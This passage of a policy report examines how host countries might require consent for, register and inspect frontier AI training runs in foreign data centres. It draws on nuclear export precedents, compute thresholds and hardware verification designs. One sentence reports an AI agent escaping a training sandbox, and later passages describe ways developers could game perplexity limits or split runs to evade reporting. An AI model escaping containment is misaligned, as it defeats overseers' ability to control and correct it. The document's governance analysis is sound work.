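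| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Stop companies from embargoed countries renting large amounts of computing power | None, unless the work is for such a company |
| Chip Security Act, pending | Detect smuggling | None |

Some uses remain off limits even for approved companies. The January 2025 terms forbade validated end-users from supporting human rights abuses or the military and intelligence services of embargoed countries. General export rules, which still apply to buyers on the UAE list, restrict supplies for certain weapons programmes. These restrictions might apply to a company that set out to train a model for designing missiles, but they would not apply to a commercial developer whose general-purpose model turned out to have unintended dangerous abilities.

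No published term now in force requires an approved user to report a large training run, test the model during training or stop if the tests go badly. Under the July rule, OpenAI could train its next model in Abu Dhabi without telling BIS what it was training. This omission is understandable, because BIS wrote the rules to control who gets American technology, and the United States can regulate its own developers directly. But a host country concerned about the model itself has nothing in the chip terms to copy.

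The United States has used export controls against a developer's finished models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department forced the American company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, recounts this in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The episode shows how quickly an exporting state can act when the developer is under its own jurisdiction. However, Anthropic had already trained the models, so the order could restrict access to them but not prevent their creation.

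### The UAE list and programmatic consent

The UAE list works somewhat like programmatic consent, because a trusted buyer no longer has to make a separate request each time. But the nuclear approvals were usually much more specific about what the buyer could do. The 1984 approval for Sweden and Norway, for example, covered only reprocessing at two named plants. The UAE list names the recipients but doesn't limit the number of chips or specify their purpose. Its address entries for G42 and Core42 read only "[RESERVED]", and a note lets exporters deliver to any of an approved company's addresses in the country.

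The approvals also differ in how firmly they bind the United States. Japan's 30-year consent was part of an agreement between governments, and the United States could not easily suspend it. The UAE list is an American regulation that BIS issued without advance notice or public comment, and BIS could remove a company in the same way. G42 and Core42 will need a new decision in less than nine months, although the other approvals have no end date. According to Just Security, the arrangement could be vulnerable to a change of leadership in Washington. Chips that have already arrived would still work, so the threat of removal is strongest against a company that expects to keep buying.

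The consent Japan received also depended on IAEA inspection of its entire nuclear industry. BIS keeps an export control officer in the Emirates who works with the local authorities to watch for diversion of sensitive goods, but nobody is assigned to inspect training runs there. The chip conditions also include no promise about training comparable to the Emirates' 2009 promise not to enrich or reprocess.

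## What power a host country has over a foreign training run

The published American chip terms do not limit what an approved user trains, so a host country that wanted limits would have to impose its own. It has plenty of legal power to do so, because a data centre needs land, electricity and permits from the country it stands in. But its bargaining power depends on how easily the developer could train elsewhere and on what the host would lose by acting.

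### Legal powers over the site

| Power | When the host can use it | Possible use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning permission | Before construction | Approve the site only if the operator promises to report large runs | Planning law may allow only conditions about land and the environment |
| Grid connection | Before construction, and later if the contract allows disconnection | Limit or cut the power | Also stops harmless work, and some sites generate their own electricity |
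| Operating licence | Throughout | Require reports and suspend the licence after a breach | Some countries only register data centres |
| Investment review | When a foreign company invests | Attach conditions to ownership | May not cover a developer that only rents |
| Import permit | When chips arrive | Tie the chips to a declared site and use | Does nothing about chips already installed |
| Contract terms | Throughout, if the state supplies land, power or money | Audit rights and financial penalties | Bind only the companies that signed |
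| Criminal law | During and after the run | Prosecute managers who hide a run | The people responsible may be abroad |

Norway already has several of these powers. Since January 2025, anyone who sells data centre services there has had to register with Nkom, the telecoms regulator. Companies that run data centres for their own use must also register if the site has more than 0.5 megawatts of electrical capacity (Gimmingsrud, Oddbjørnsen and Bernt 2025, in the legal guide *TMT 2025*). At about 1,000 watts per chip, 0.5 megawatts is enough for fewer than 500 AI chips, so any commercial site that could train a leading model has to register. However, registration is not a licence, so the operator can start work as soon as it has registered.

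Norway requires data centre operators to state their electrical capacity and estimate how much of their power will go to cryptocurrency mining, according to slides from its regulator published by Datacenter Forum. The trade publication DCD (2025) reports that the law was partly meant to discourage miners. The slides show no similar question about AI training, but Norway could add one.

The law also gives the government stronger powers, set out in Nkom's English translation, *Electronic Communications Act* (2024). The ministry can require operators to keep a current list of customers and the location of their equipment in the building, and to give the police and intelligence services prompt access to information. Under section 3-8, it can order an operator to restrict the use of its services for reasons of "national security or other important societal interests". The section does not mention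 AI, but a minister could plausibly use it to stop a dangerous training run.

A customer list may still omit the developer. If a cloud company rents the building and then rents out computing power to a developer, the building's operator may know only the cloud company. Foreign states have also rented servers in Norway while posing as legitimate businesses, according to the Norwegian Government's *An industry that contributes to a more secure and prepared Norway*. *New Electronic Communications Act*, by the law firm BAHR, notes that the government called registration a first step and said that later laws might cover hosting companies too.

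Malaysia's controls apply to high-performance AI chips of US origin. In July 2025 its trade ministry, MITI, announced in *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) that anyone sending these chips out of the country or through it needs a permit. The rule was still in force a year later, according to the WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026). But it does not cover chips imported for use in Malaysia, as an analyst told the news agency Bernama, so it gives the government no say over training there.

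Malaysia adopted the permit largely to help enforce American policy. The ministry told companies to comply with international obligations "to avoid any secondary sanctions on their businesses". Smuggling had been a problem. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. ASNO looks for the same kind of mismatch when it compares two countries' reports on Australian uranium.

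### Who operates data centres abroad

A host's legal power is weaker in practice if the operator also answers to another government. To see how often this happens, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, examined 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. The projects were in 123 countries and worth about $360 billion. The researchers searched for projects in 193 countries with Perplexity, an AI search tool, and used ordinary searches where it found nothing clear. They checked every entry by hand against news articles, government announcements and industry reports.

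Few projects disclose how many chips they have, so the researchers used investment as a rough measure of computing power. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services there.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company, including in China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
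| Other domestic company | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | Negligible | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these account for almost half of the total value. Among projects with a known operator, the American share of investment was about 75%. All these figures are uncertain because a large share has no known operator, and China probably runs more projects than the public record shows. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the big Gulf agreements of May 2025.

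International law lets a state regulate what happens on its territory, but also what its own companies do abroad. Microsoft's data centre in another country is therefore subject to both that country's law and American law. Richardson and colleagues estimated how much of the world's computing power the United States could claim authority over. They started with an estimate that 54% of it is in the United States and added the American-operated share of the rest:

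0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76, or 76%.

Such a claim does not guarantee control, which also depends on whether the company cooperates and what the host does. If a host ordered an American company to hand over records of a training run and the US government forbade it, the company would have to break one country's law. It would probably defy the host, because it has more to lose in the United States, where most of its business usually is.

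A host could avoid this conflict by using a domestic operator, but it would still face American pressure if that operator depended on American chips. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) compares four Gulf projects and finds very different arrangements. Saudi Arabia's Humain is expected to own and operate its planned "AI factories", though it depends on American chips. At Stargate UAE, the huge campus planned in Abu Dhabi, G42 owns the buildings, while American companies are expected to run the main AI systems.

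### Offers of legal immunity

Some hosts may give up part of their legal power to attract customers. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation. It would let a foreign government have a data centre in Saudi Arabia for its own use, with privileges and immunities set by an agreement between the two states. Companies could also run centres there for customers whose data would remain under a designated foreign country's law. People often call such sites "data embassies".

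A bank or a foreign ministry might store its records in Saudi Arabia if Saudi courts and police could not demand them. But if the same immunity covered a training run, Saudi officials might have no right to enter the building or ask what the developer was doing. The government could avoid this by protecting customers' data while still requiring the operator to report large runs. It would have to include that requirement in the original agreement, because a customer that already has full immunity has little reason to give it up.

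Companies can also agree to keep disputes out of the host's courts. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the two companies signed a binding agreement on security and compliance with American export law. Chavez reports that it provides for financial penalties and arbitration in London. The American and Emirati governments helped shape the agreement, but a joint committee of the two companies oversees it. To enforce terms on training, a host would need to be a party to such a contract or put the terms in its own law.

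### How much computing power is outside the United States

Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. All other potential hosts share the remaining 18%. If American companies operate 56% of that remainder, as in the AI projects that Richardson and colleagues studied, the United States could claim authority over about 82% of the total.

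Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

The other countries' 18% is still a great deal. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million "H100-equivalents", a unit based on one widely used Nvidia chip. On that basis, countries other than the United States and China have about 3.1 million. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, so at 40% of full speed all of them together could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in

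5 × 10^26 / (3.1 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 400,000 seconds,

which is less than five days. Nobody could really use them this way, because they belong to many companies in dozens of countries and are busy with other work. But a few large sites abroad could train a leading model over several months.

It is harder to tell how much frontier training happens abroad today. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* uses Epoch AI's data to show that models from the United States and China account for nearly all estimated frontier training compute. But it assigns compute to the country associated with each model, so an American model trained in Abu Dhabi would still count as American.

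### Bargaining before and after construction

A developer will accept a host's condition if complying would hurt it less than leaving. Before construction, a developer that leaves loses only the site's advantage over the next best one, which may be small. Just Security estimates that before the war with Iran, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the Emirates and two years in the United States. A condition that delayed several training runs by a few weeks each could cancel out that two-month head start.

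Leaving is much more expensive after construction. Nobody can move the building, the cooling system or the grid connection, and a replacement could take two years. Scholars of foreign investment call this shift the obsolescing bargain. The pattern is familiar in mining, where a government may offer low taxes to attract a company and raise them once the mine is open.

Data centres fit this pattern less well than mines do. The owner can ship the chips elsewhere if export rules allow, and idle chips lose value quickly. The developer often rents, so it may have little money tied up in the site. It can copy a partly trained model to another data centre and continue training there if enough suitable chips are available.

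In the Emirates, much of the investment at risk belongs to the host's side. G42 is paying for the Abu Dhabi campus, whose first phase will reportedly cost $30 billion. Officials had said OpenAI would be the first tenant and eventually take 20% of the capacity. But BenLurkin (2026), in *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone*, reposted a Wall Street Journal report from September that OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease. The more G42 builds before a tenant commits, the more it needs one, so construction can strengthen the AI developer's bargaining position instead of the host's.

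A host that stops a run after construction could also lose rent and tax revenue, and other investors might worry that it would do the same to them. The United States could respond by restricting further chip exports, which would matter most to a country that still wants to expand.

### Why hosts might have leverage, and why they might not

The best argument that host countries have leverage is that electricity and permits are scarce in the United States. Brookings says a grid connection can take years in some places. Some counties have suspended new data centre construction, and several states are considering it. If American developers need more power than they can get at home, they will need foreign sites. Brookings warns that host countries could then gain "structural leverage" over American technology, and that this leverage would be expensive to undo.

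A host country can have power over a training run even if the developer could eventually replace it, as long as replacing it would take longer than the developer can wait. Stanford HAI finds that the world's AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it would grow almost elevenfold in the two years needed to build a new site, and a developer that lost a major data centre could fall far behind. A single enormous campus would give its host more power than many small sites would, because the developer could not easily replace all of it at once.

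The same growth makes any existing site less important over time. A campus with 5% of the world's computing power today would have less than 0.5% in two years if it did not expand. The host would have to keep attracting investment to maintain its leverage, so it would have a strong reason not to upset investors.

Host countries may have little leverage because so much data-centre capacity is being built in the United States. The first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus is planned at one gigawatt, only 3–5% of the 20 to 30 gigawatts that Epoch AI expects American AI data centres to need by late 2027. Developers can also choose which work to send abroad. Inference, or answering users' questions, works better close to the users, but training can happen almost anywhere. A developer that disliked a host's rules could keep its training runs in the United States and use the foreign site only for inference,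 leaving the host with no training runs to inspect.

Hosts also compete with one another. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates both want to be the Gulf's centre for AI, and MGX, an Emirati state-backed investor, is putting money into a data centre in Paris. A country with strict terms could lose projects to one with looser terms, as American reactor makers lost orders to German ones in the 1970s.

A host country probably lacks the leverage to block runs or delay them for months, because few countries offer enough to make a leading developer accept that. But a duty to give advance notice of large runs would be a very small burden, and a developer might accept it in exchange for quick permits or cheap power. The best time to ask is before the host has spent its own money on the site.

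### The attacks on Gulf data centres

Iran's attacks have weakened the Gulf states' bargaining position. In March 2026, they damaged three Amazon facilities, two in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Further disruption in April took Amazon's whole Bahrain region offline, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026). In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again.

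Amazon divides each cloud region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres meant to keep working if another zone fails. On September 15 the company said it could not recover data stored only in its Bahrain region or in one of its three Emirati zones. Most customers had already moved elsewhere. Amazon is still replacing equipment in the Emirates and does not plan another update on Bahrain until early 2027.

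These were cloud data centres, and nothing suggests that a frontier training run was lost. But a developer choosing a site now has to consider the risk of losing tens of thousands of chips. Just Security modelled the cost of the war by assuming a six-month construction delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and annual war insurance at 0.5% of the investment. Under these assumptions, a data centre in the Emirates would probably earn less than one in the United States. The delay alone would put the Emirati site four months behind the American one instead of two months ahead.

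The Emirates is also revising its plan for the five-gigawatt campus, six people told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The government had planned a single site of ten square miles. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes the new plan as a network of smaller, hardened sites. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 adds that the first phase will probably go ahead with better protection, and that officials are considering air defences and putting some facilities underground (*中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图*, 2026). G42 says construction is on schedule.

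Spreading the campus across several sites would make it harder to destroy but would reduce the leverage the Emirates get from hosting one very large site. A developer could leave one location without giving up the others, and the government would have more places to oversee. The war has probably made the Emirates more dependent on American military help, which makes it riskier for them to defy Washington over an American company's training run.

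### What a suppliers' group of hosts would need

Hosts could limit this competition by agreeing on common terms, as uranium exporters did through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. No such group of hosts seems to exist. To work, it would need enough members that a developer could not easily avoid its rules by training elsewhere. The Gulf states could not do this alone, and even a group of every country except the United States and China would cover only about 18% of AI computing power.

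The United States would therefore have to join, or at least apply similar rules at home. It might resist letting other countries influence how American companies train their models, but in return it could gain access to American operators' sites abroad. It has legal authority over those operators but may need the host's permission to inspect their sites. Richardson and colleagues expect that it would have to negotiate such claims of authority with host governments. A host could grant access in exchange for a share of the information about large runs.

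Members would also need the same definition of a run that requires notice or approval, or a developer could choose the country with the highest threshold. They would have to tell each other about refusals, so that a developer could not take a refused run to another member without that government knowing. They would also need to add up the training done on one model in different countries. Otherwise a developer might do the pretraining in Norway and the reinforcement learning in the Emirates, with each stage below the limit.

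The hardest problem may be rewarding hosts for restraint. A host that turns away a large project loses investment, and a neighbour that accepts the project gains it. The United States could make cooperation worthwhile by giving members easier access to chips, nearly all of which depend on American designs. Without a reward of this kind, the countries most eager to attract data centres would have the least reason to join.

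## Consent terms a host country could write for training runs

A host country could put its conditions in an operating licence, a treaty or both. A licence under its own law would bind the operator for as long as the site is running. A treaty with the developer's home state could still apply after the developer has taken the weights abroad. Most of the uranium exporters' clauses fit one document or the other, though some become much weaker, and the right to demand the material back has no good counterpart.

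### The uranium clauses rewritten for a data centre

The developer often rents the chips, so it may never deal with the host's regulator. The operator's licence could forbid renting out computing power for a large run unless the developer accepts the host's terms in the rental contract. No host seems to have adopted a full set of such terms, and the deadlines below are illustrative.

| Clause | Who must comply | What they submit | Who decides, and by when | Match with uranium |
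|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Developer | Statement of the model's purpose | Regulator, within 30 days | Weak |
| Register | Operator | Chip counts every six months; computing time per customer every month | Regulator questions any gaps within 30 days | Good |
| Prior consent | Developer and operator | Planned FLOP, dates, sites and safety tests | Regulator, within 30 days | Good until the weights leave |
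| Inspection | Operator and developer | Access to the site, logs and staff | Regulator, at 24 hours' notice | Depends on what inspectors can measure |
| Fallback inspection | Operator, developer and its home state | The access that international inspectors had | Automatic on the day the international scheme lapses | Nothing to fall back from yet |
| Obligations on weights | Developer, and its home state under a treaty | Notice of any transfer or major further training | Regulator, within 30 days and before the step | Weak once the weights are abroad |
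| Suspension for breach | Operator and developer | Explanation and a plan to fix the breach | Regulator, at once, with a review within 14 days | Stronger than uranium during a run |
| Return of material | Developer | At most, a certificate of deletion | Regulator can demand it but cannot confirm it | None |

A promise of peaceful use means less for a general-purpose model than for uranium. A developer can truthfully say it is training a programming assistant, and the same model may turn out to be good at breaking into computers. The host could write a narrower ban, such as one on deliberately training a model to design weapons. That would give prosecutors a case against a developer that lied, but it would not prevent a developer from training a dangerous model by accident.

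The register is easier to adapt because chips don't blend together as uranium does, so the host can count them without a rule of equivalence. The host would also want to know what the chips were being used for. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company puts 64% into research on making models more capable and 19% into serving customers, while 7% sits idle. They aim to slow AI development by shifting computing power away from capabilities research, but a host could require the disclosures without requiring the shift.

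Uranium exporters require consent for high enrichment, retransfer and reprocessing. In a data centre, the rough equivalents are taking a run past a set threshold, sending the weights abroad and training a finished model further. Consent to send the weights abroad may be the most valuable to the host, because the host loses control of them once they leave. But developers may want to save copies abroad during a run in case something breaks. The host would have to forbid these backups from the start, and many developers would object.

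Australia's fallback clause provides for other inspectors if IAEA inspectors leave. A host would have to begin with its own inspectors, since no international agency inspects data centres. If governments later create such an agency, the host could let it take over inspections and keep the right to resume them. That right would be hard to use if the host had dismissed all its trained staff.

Obligations on the weights cannot follow the proportionality rule. When 40% of an enrichment plant's feed is Australian, 40% of the product carries Australian conditions. But if 40% of a model's training takes place in Norway, nobody can identify 40% of the weights as Norwegian. Norway would need an all-or-nothing rule, such as applying its conditions to any model that received at least a fifth of its training there. Two hosts could then each attach conditions to the whole model, much as Canada and the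 United States both did to the same Japanese fuel.

The host must also decide when a modified model counts as a new one. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its AI rules treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Further training could add a dangerous skill while using far less compute than that.

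A host country is better placed to suspend work than Australia, which cannot switch off a French reprocessing plant. Its regulator could order the operator to cut off one customer and leave the rest of the site running. The regulator would have to act during the run, because afterwards the developer would lose only future computing time.

A demand for return works only if the holder no longer has the item after handing it over. A developer could send back the model weights and keep a copy, and a certificate of deletion would prove very little. The host could instead require a cash deposit before the run, which the developer would lose if it broke the terms. Losing the deposit would punish the breach but not undo it, and a deposit large enough to deter a leading developer might also cause it to train in another country.

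### Cloud operators as record keepers

The operator is the obvious party to keep the register because it already measures usage to bill customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argued that cloud companies should act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks check their customers to prevent money laundering. Cloud companies would protect models from theft, keep records, check some of the information customers gave them and cut off customers who broke the rules.

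Heim's group concluded that operators could probably use billing records and basic technical data to tell large-scale training from inference and to work out how much computing a customer had used. Operators would need access to the customer's code and data to check what data went into a model or whether the developer had run a particular safety test. A host country that relied only on operators would therefore learn how large a run was but very little about the model.

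Customers could also split a run between several cloud companies so that none of them saw a reportable amount. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to the US Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) suggested that each company share information about customers approaching the threshold. A cryptographic method called private set intersection would let the companies find the customers they had in common without revealing the rest of their lists. Heim and Egan also suggested reports every six months on how much computing power went to each region, since a jump in smaller jobs might indicate evasion. A host could require these measures of operators on its territory, but it would need other governments' help to detect a run split across borders.

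The United States began to build such a system and then dropped much of it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The order initially defined such a model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

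According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 American rule on remote access covers customers whose ultimate parent company is in an embargoed country or Macau, even if they are based elsewhere. An operator with a large customer therefore needs to know who owns it, but the rule does not require a report on what an ordinary customer trains.

Under the Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, cloud companies could voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department (IANS, 2026, *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act*). A host country that wanted routine reports of large runs would have to require them itself.

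### Which runs should need consent

A consent clause needs a trigger that the developer and the regulator can both apply without much argument.

| Trigger | When the host can apply it | Whose figures it needs | Likely way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total FLOP | Before the run, from the plan | Developer's and operator's | Split the run, or train more efficiently |
| Cluster size | When the chips arrive | Operator's | Link several smaller sites |
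| Evaluated capability | During and after the run | Developer's or an independent tester's | Test too little or too late |
| Perplexity | During pretraining, or earlier from a forecast | Developer's | Rely more on reinforcement learning |

Cluster size is a better test of which sites must register than of which runs need consent, because a huge cluster may be used only to answer users' questions. The registration limit also has to be fairly low, because developers could combine several smaller sites for one large run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that this could be done with sites of around 5,000 chips each. They expect developers to use a few big data centres while large runs are legal, and to hide the runs by spreading them across many small ones if governments ban them.

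Ideally, a regulator would approve a run based on a safety case, a structured argument that the developer can build the model safely. Scher and Thiergart use a compute threshold as a stand-in because they think researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough for that. A small country's regulator would have at least as much trouble judging a safety case.

Capability tests measure potential harm more directly. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers specify in advance which capabilities would be intolerable, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. In one kind of test, novices attempt key steps of a simulated attack with and without the model, and testers measure how much the model improves their success rate. Developers use such results to help decide whether to continue developing a model or release it. But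 a test shows only what a partly trained model can already do, so a host country cannot use it to decide whether to let a run begin.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's perplexity figures to support the proposal for common limits, even though the figures would help competitors. OpenAI's leaders took up the idea a week later in *People must remain in control of the future*. Under the proposal, developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen after a breach. A host would have to settle all three points before putting the proposal into a licence.

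In Anthropic's reply, Kaplan matched OpenAI's disclosure by sharing Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thinks it has drawbacks as a basis for limits, which a complete system would have to address. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that developers would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and could use the delay to find better training methods. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

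Developers could also game the measure. A model's perplexity is infinite if it gives zero probability to any fragment that occurs in the test text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick, but might struggle to tell whether a new way of splitting up text was cheating or ordinary research.

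Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal if a reasonable third party adjudicates it. They worry more that developers would keep discovering better training methods without using them, then advance very quickly if the limit were relaxed or a company broke it. They also think today's pretrained models may be good enough for further training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher.

Total FLOP is the best way for a host to decide who must apply for consent, because the developer knows the figure in advance and the operator can check it. Capability tests are better for deciding whether a run may continue. It could also be useful to include perplexity in the application, but few host regulators could police a limit based on it.

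### The EU's 10^25 threshold

The EU's AI Act is a legal precedent for a FLOP trigger. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The EU amended the act in July 2026, and the most important change, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), was to postpone obligations for high-risk AI systems. The threshold is still 10^25 in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the act.

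The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects most developers to know early, because training a large model "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources", according to its guidelines, quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold is less capable than expected, but it has to prove this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it. A host country could copy this arrangement by using a threshold to decide most cases and letting either side contest the result.

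The EU rule requires a developer to notify the Commission but not to get its consent, so the developer doesn't have to stop training while the Commission considers the notification. The developer must still test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2, 2026.

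The threshold does not depend on where the training takes place. The duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market, including companies based elsewhere, so they cover a model trained in Abu Dhabi and sold in Paris. They would probably not cover a model trained in France if the developer kept it off the EU market, although the Commission counts some internal uses as placing a model on the market.

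A host can therefore borrow the EU's threshold and procedure, but it would have to apply them to runs on its territory instead of models on its market. It would have much less bargaining power than the EU, because a developer can avoid the host's rule by training in another country but can avoid the EU's rule only by giving up European customers.

### How long a review can take

Suppose a site has 35,000 chips, the number of GB300s that the United States allowed G42 and Humain to buy. Assume that each chip can do 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second and that the run achieves 40% of full speed. The cluster then performs

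35,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3.5 × 10^19 operations a second.

At that rate it passes 10^25 FLOP in 286,000 seconds, or 3.3 days, and 10^26 in 33 days. The same assumptions give these times for other clusters:

| Total training FLOP | 5,000 chips | 35,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 23 days | 3.3 days | 1.2 days |
| 10^26 | 231 days | 33 days | 12 days |
| 5 × 10^26 (about Grok 4's size) | 3.2 years | 165 days | 58 days |

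If a regulator first heard of the run on the 35,000-chip cluster at 10^25 FLOP and took 30 days to review it, the run would pass 10^26 just as the review ended. The EU allows two weeks for giving notice, so if a developer waited until it had crossed the threshold, the cluster could reach 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP by the deadline. American law requires 15 days between publishing a nuclear approval and putting it into effect, which is more than four times as long as this cluster needs to reach the EU threshold.

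The developer therefore has to apply before the run starts, or the host has to set the consent point much later. If the host let the run begin and required consent before it reached 10^26 FLOP, the 35,000-chip site could keep working during a 30-day review, and the regulator could see early test results. But a refusal would waste a month of computing, so officials would be under pressure to approve.

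The same rule would fail at a site with 100,000 chips, which would reach 10^26 in 12 days. A developer there would have to apply at least 18 days before starting. A licence could handle both cases by requiring the developer to apply at least 30 days before the run would reach the consent point at its planned speed.

The host also has to decide what happens if its regulator misses the deadline. Automatic refusal is safer, but it would let a slow regulator hold up a very expensive cluster indefinitely, and developers would consider that when choosing a site. Most hosts have too little leverage to insist on automatic refusal. A more realistic rule would automatically approve overdue applications for runs up to a fixed size and require a decision for larger ones.

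### Approving one run or a whole programme

With case-by-case consent, the regulator can use the latest evidence for each run, but it needs enough staff to review them all. The 35,000-chip site could complete at most 11 runs of 10^26 FLOP a year, which a small expert office might be able to review. If the runs were 10^25 FLOP each, the site could complete up to 110 a year, or about two a week. An office with that workload would probably start approving runs routinely, as the United States did with reprocessing requests before 1978.

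Programmatic consent makes more sense for the smaller runs. The host could approve a named developer's programme at named sites, with a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP for each model and a list of tests to perform during training. The developer would report each run without waiting for approval. It would need separate consent for each run above the ceiling.

Greenberg objected to 30-year reprocessing consents because nobody can assess a risk that far ahead. The objection applies even more strongly to training runs. The compute used in the largest runs grew more than twentyfold between GPT-4 and Grok 4, and better training methods mean that a fixed compute ceiling allows more capable models each year. If consents expired after a year, the host could lower the ceiling at each renewal.

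Developers would object that they cannot commit billions of dollars to a site on a one-year permit. Japan wanted long-term consent for similar reasons. The host could compromise by fixing the procedure for a decade, including the deadlines and the permitted grounds for refusal, while renewing the ceiling and the tests annually.

The host should also be able to suspend a programme more easily than the United States could suspend Japan's. OpenAI has said that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, an enclosed computing environment. It said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and a less cautious company might have continued. The consent could require a developer to report such an escape within a day and stop the affected run until the regulator had reviewed it.

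## What a host could verify inside a declared data centre

A host's consent terms are worth little unless its inspectors can check what the operator and the developer report. A declared site is one where the operator has reported the building and its chips. Inspectors there would count the chips, account for their computing time, tell training from other work, check the declared runs against what the chips did, and test the resulting model. They could count chips today with ordinary methods. For the other checks, researchers published measurements in 2026, mostly on single chips, but the complete inspection systems described below exist only as designs.

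### Inspection schemes since 2023

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) takes nuclear inspection as a precedent, because the same kinds of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or bomb material. In Shavit's scheme, each chip's built-in software occasionally saves a copy of the model weights in its memory. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, with the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and check that every saved copy fits a declared transcript. Countries that make chips track where they go, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

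A large run leaves traces on so many chips that the sample can be small. If an undeclared run used 5,000 of a site's 35,000 chips, the chance of finding at least one of them in 20 random picks would be

1 − (1 − 5,000/35,000)^20 ≈ 0.95.

But this works only if the operator cannot alter the software that saves the copies. Shavit acknowledged that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features.

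*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews to describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others. The layers are security features in the chips, taps on network cables, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues concluded that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, while the layers based on people could offer some assurance with little preparation.

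Another approach builds the inspector's rules into hardware. James Petrie and colleagues developed this approach, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), in a 2025 report for ARIA, a British research agency. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a "guarantee processor" that sits beside the AI chip, counts its operations and records hashes (digital fingerprints) of the training data. If someone breaks into the casing, the device destroys its secret keys. Related proposals would require prior consent by giving several parties keys that a developer needs to start a run. Ansari found no prototype of this shared control and lists an unresponsive keyholder among the unsolved problems, which is similar to the problem of a regulator missing its deadline.

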